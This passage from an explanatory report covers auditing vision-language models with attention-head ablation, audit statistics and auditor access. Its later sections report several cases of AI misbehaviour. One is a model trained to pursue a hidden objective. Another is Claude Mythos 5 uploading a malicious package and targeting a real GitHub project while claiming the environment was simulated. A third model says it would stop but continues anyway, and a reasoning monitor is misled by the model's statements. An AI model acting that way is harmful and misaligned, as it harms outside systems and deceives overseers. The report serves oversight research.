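4. Change the circumstances of use. The overseer should put the same question after a long conversation, because the image's share of attention tends to fall as text accumulates, and the alarm might sound more often for that reason alone. She should also test objects, photographs and question formats that played no part in choosing the heads or the threshold.

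Probes that read a model before it answers also need these tests. Word position can't have helped Kogilathota and colleagues' hallucination probes, but a natural baseline for them would be a rule that predicts hallucinations using only which of the six test collections a question came from.

The second test takes the most work because it needs many matched cases. With 20 banners of each kind, Li and colleagues' interval for the AUROC was 0.32 wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many cases, or about 80 answers from memory and 80 from the picture. If a model gave the remembered colour for only 4% of recoloured pictures, as the best model that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested did, the overseer would need about 2,000 pictures to collect 80 answers from memory.

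## What an auditor could do with a located component

A developer might claim that its VLM answers from the image when image and memory conflict, and an auditor would need to check that claim systematically. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that a strong audit makes its questions, thresholds and sampling limits clear, because a company can more easily dispute a weak one. Lietzow and colleagues did not propose or test an audit, but we can use the attention heads they located to work through an example and see what internal evidence would contribute.

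### Defining the claim

The developer's claim is too vague to test, because a conflict could be a recoloured strawberry or a misleading sentence in the prompt, and it is unclear whether the model should answer from the image always or only usually. The auditor could test a narrower claim, that when asked the colour of an everyday object pictured in an unusual colour, the model names the usual one at most 1% of the time. To support this with 95% confidence, she would need about 300 pictures with no failures, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 pictures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If she allowed for one failure, she would need about 475.

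Her pictures should come from the intended use. A model that passes with strawberries may still fill in findings on an X-ray from memory.

The claim also determines which runs she should compare when she searches for heads. The main search by Lietzow and colleagues changed the question, whereas the auditor's claim covers only questions about the picture. Their second search fits the claim better because it kept the prompt fixed and changed the image. It was meant to find components that read the colour in the image, but its results are harder to interpret. In the two PaliGemma models, switching off the attention heads it selected changed 36% and 26% of memory-based answers, but only 17% and 2% of image-based ones. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to describe them as the heads that read the colour in the image.

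### Finding the heads and confirming them

The auditor has to search the exact model version under audit, since lists of heads transfer poorly even between models of one family. She should then check that the list doesn't depend on a few pictures. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their selection five times for each of the five models, leaving out a different fifth of the pictures each time. They got exactly the original list in 19 of the 25 cases, and the overlap never fell below 0.88. The heads that entered or left the list were all close to the cut-off. This is reassuring, though the test is mild because each repetition kept 80% of the pictures.

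A stable list may still consist of heads that respond to the word "usually". To run the experiment that Lietzow and colleagues propose for this problem, the auditor would combine both questions with both versions of the picture and calculate for each head

interaction = [R(usually, recoloured) − R(here, recoloured)] − [R(usually, normal) − R(here, normal)]

where R is an average reading from the head, such as the share of its attention on the image. Suppose a head directs 40% of its attention to the image when the question says "here" and 20% when it says "usually", whichever picture it gets. The interaction is then −20 − (−20) = 0, and the head is probably following the wording. If the gap is only 5 points with normal pictures, the interaction is −15 points, which would suggest that the head reacts to the conflict itself.

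To confirm the list of heads, the auditor has to keep it fixed and test it on pictures and wordings not used in the search. The published ablation rates don't come from such a test. For colours, Lietzow and colleagues measured the rates on the same pictures they had used to choose the heads. For the WHOOPS! pictures, they ran the search again and switched off the heads it found. In the smaller Qwen model, this second search found 13 heads, including eight of the original nine. These results show that the search works on new material, but they don't show how well the original list would have worked on it.

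She also needs to know that switching off the heads doesn't simply damage the model's vision. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* describes a suitable control, in which researchers suppressed attention to the image in the heads they had linked to conflicts between image and memory, then tested two models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. Accuracy did not change, although removing the image reduced it to the 50% expected from guessing. The auditor could also switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads as a second control.

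### A worked example

An auditor with a list of heads could use it to look for answers that came from memory. She would record the model's answer, switch off the listed heads, ask the question again, and flag the original answer if the model changes to the rival answer. This takes one extra run per question.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come from memory and 900 from the image. The table applies the ablation rates that Lietzow and colleagues measured, all of which come from constructed conflicts. The last column repeats the calculation with their WHOOPS! rates.

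| Model | Answers from memory flagged (of 100) | Answers from the image flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right | Same share with WHOOPS! rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 85 | 13 | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68 | 22 | 76% | 47% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75 | 68 | 53% | 23% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 96 | 7 | 93% | 36% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 89 | 15 | 85% | 64% |

At the colour rates, between 53% and 93% of the flags are correct, depending on the model. LLaVA-NeXT has the lowest share because ablation changes 7.5% of its image-based answers, and there are nine times as many of these as answers from memory. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers came from memory, the range would fall to between 17% and 71%.

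Some of these rates are based on very few pictures. The measured false-alarm rate for the smaller PaliGemma is one picture in 121, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. In that case, about 70% of its flags would be correct instead of 93%.

A more basic problem is that the detection rates come from questions about the usual colour, where answering from memory is correct, and not from the mistakes the auditor is looking for. The same heads may well be involved in both, but nobody can infer the detection rate for those mistakes from the published figures.

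An auditor may care less about individual answers than about how often the model relies on memory. If she knew both rates, she could correct the number of flags for misses and false alarms:

share from memory = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With 90 flags in 1,000 answers from the larger Qwen model, this gives (0.090 − 0.024) / (0.684 − 0.024), or 10%, which is the share assumed in the example. Suppose instead that none of the answers came from memory and the true false-alarm rate was 6.1%, as on WHOOPS!, rather than 2.4%. The auditor would count 61 flags and conclude that 5.6% of the answers came from memory. An error of that size makes the method useless for checking claims about shares as small as 1%.

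### Comparison with changing the image

An auditor can easily test the same claim from behaviour alone by showing the model a red strawberry and then a blue one, asking for the colour in the picture each time, and checking whether the answer changes. Lietzow and colleagues ran this comparison before they looked inside their models. Accuracy on questions about the colour in the picture fell by at most 7.3 percentage points when the objects had unusual colours. Some of the extra errors may have been confusions between similar shades, so the models may have named the remembered colour even less often than the drop suggests, unless they also named it by chance on other pictures.

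For pictures like these, the internal test adds nothing. The auditor knows that the strawberry is blue, so she can already tell from the answer "red" that the model did not follow the picture. With an ordinary red strawberry, the test can't flag anything, because the image and memory both give "red" and there is no other answer to switch to. She could check directly for reliance on memory by recolouring the strawberry. She could instead measure how much the score of "red" drops when the heads are off, but she would first have to find out what size of drop indicates such reliance.

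Internals become more useful when nobody knows the right answer. A hospital might have 1,000 archived scans with the model's answers and no time to recheck them all. If the rates for the larger Qwen model held, a radiologist who looked at the 90 answers the test flagged would find 68 of the 100 that came from memory, compared with about nine in a random selection of 90. Editing the scans instead would be difficult, because changing a lung convincingly takes far more skill than changing a colour. The hospital would still need to check a sample of scans to establish that the rates hold for X-rays, and it could not treat the unflagged answers as safe, because the test would have missed 32 that came from memory.

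Internal tests can also distinguish between two causes of the same mistake. Suppose a model calls a blue strawberry red. If it answers "blue" when the heads are switched off, the colour information had reached the language model, and the developer should work on how the model chooses between the image and its stored knowledge. If it still answers "red", the encoder may have failed to capture the colour, or the model may have another route to the remembered answer. A colour probe could help to decide which.

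After an update, the auditor should repeat the behavioural test first, because the claim is about the model's answers. If the model now names the usual colour too often, the claim is false regardless of what the heads do. If its answers are as good as before but switching off the heads has less effect, the claim still stands and only the list of heads is out of date. Access to the weights can also help with future changes. In a case Diakopoulos gives, an auditor trains the model further herself to see whether its safeguards survive. She could test this claim the same way, by training the VLM on a hospital's written reports and checking whether it begins to rely more on memory.

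### Exercises with planted flaws

One way to test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors is to plant a flaw and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

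This result suggests that more access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from access to the model's internals, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. In a later automated exercise, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and those with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines. Neither exercise tested whether auditors can find a fault in how a model uses images.

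An auditing exercise for VLMs would not be hard to design. The organisers could train an open model to answer from memory whenever a scan carries a particular hospital's label. One team could submit any images and questions, and a second team would also have the weights. If both had the same amount of time and neither saw the training data, a difference in their results would be due to access to the weights. The organisers should include some models without a flaw, because otherwise a team that always reported a problem would do well.

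### How Anthropic investigated incidents in 2026

Real incidents are another kind of evidence, although nobody knows the right answer in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

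Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic now considers that a mistake, so its researchers examined the model's internal values to see whether they matched the statements.

The template lens measures how closely a vector resembles the average vector that comes before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, descriptions from a second tool, a natural language autoencoder, indicated that it was real, even though the nearby text expressed no such doubt.

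Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder can produce false information, and the lens only scores single words. The 44 cases are also hard to judge because the assessment gives no comparison rate for actions in an environment that really was simulated.

The researchers did attempt a comparison for a second model, an unreleased research model that had attacked systems near its target. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but it continued the task anyway in 210 of those. The autoencoder's descriptions gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. On this question,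 however, the model did not continue in only 15 of the 225 responses. At a rate of ten in 210, fewer than one of those 15 would be expected to show a sign, so the comparison is weak unless it included many responses to other questions.

Behavioural tests gave clearer results. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, they attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

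Editing a record and replaying it is like recolouring a strawberry, in that the investigator changes the evidence and sees whether the model responds. Anthropic's researchers say they have more confidence in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions than in internal readings or replays, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them. They could not identify a single root cause in the training of Mythos 5.

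Still, the Mythos 5 incident is a reason to keep working on internal signals. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Internal signals might be less prone to this error, though these results are too weak to establish that.

A second investigation concerned a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Like the figures from the first investigation, these describe the model's behaviour. Lindsey cites both investigations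 as examples of work that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in, and argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

All these cases involve agents in cybersecurity tests, not models answering questions about images. The September assessment also did not rely on located components. Its internal tools measured signals without tying them to particular heads or using ablation to test whether the behaviour depended on them. For an overseer investigating why a VLM misread a scan, the most useful lesson is probably to replay the case with a changed image or question first, then use internal readings to choose between the remaining explanations.

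### Who can get access

Anyone with enough computing power can carry out the whole procedure on an open model. For closed models, access depends mostly on the developer. Diakopoulos describes black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and notes that outside auditors can take part before release only if the company invites them or the law requires it. A hospital's auditor may need the cooperation of two companies, because the firm that sells the hospital a diagnostic tool may have built it on another company's model.

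Developers can give outside auditors broad access without including a model's internals, or they can refuse access altogether. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers a wide range of transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information, but Anthropic's description does not mention access to the models' internal values. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not previously left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and similar organisations in the United States got access.

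Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models without being invited, and this power has been in force since 2 August 2026. The Commission can use it when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

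Article 92 does not explicitly mention weights or internal values, so it is uncertain how readily the Commission could obtain what an ablation test needs. Article 55 obliges developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to test them with adversarial inputs. Neither article requires an evaluation to use evidence from a model's internals, so a developer could meet a request for evaluation results with behavioural tests alone. For the claim about image and memory, behavioural tests would also be the stronger evidence.

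An auditor who wants internal evidence from a closed model may not need access to its weights. She could write the code for the search and the ablations, keep her test pictures secret until the run, and have the developer run everything on its own machines and return only the results. To check that the developer used the released model, she could have the same run produce ordinary answers to a few hundred questions and compare them with the answers she gets as a customer.
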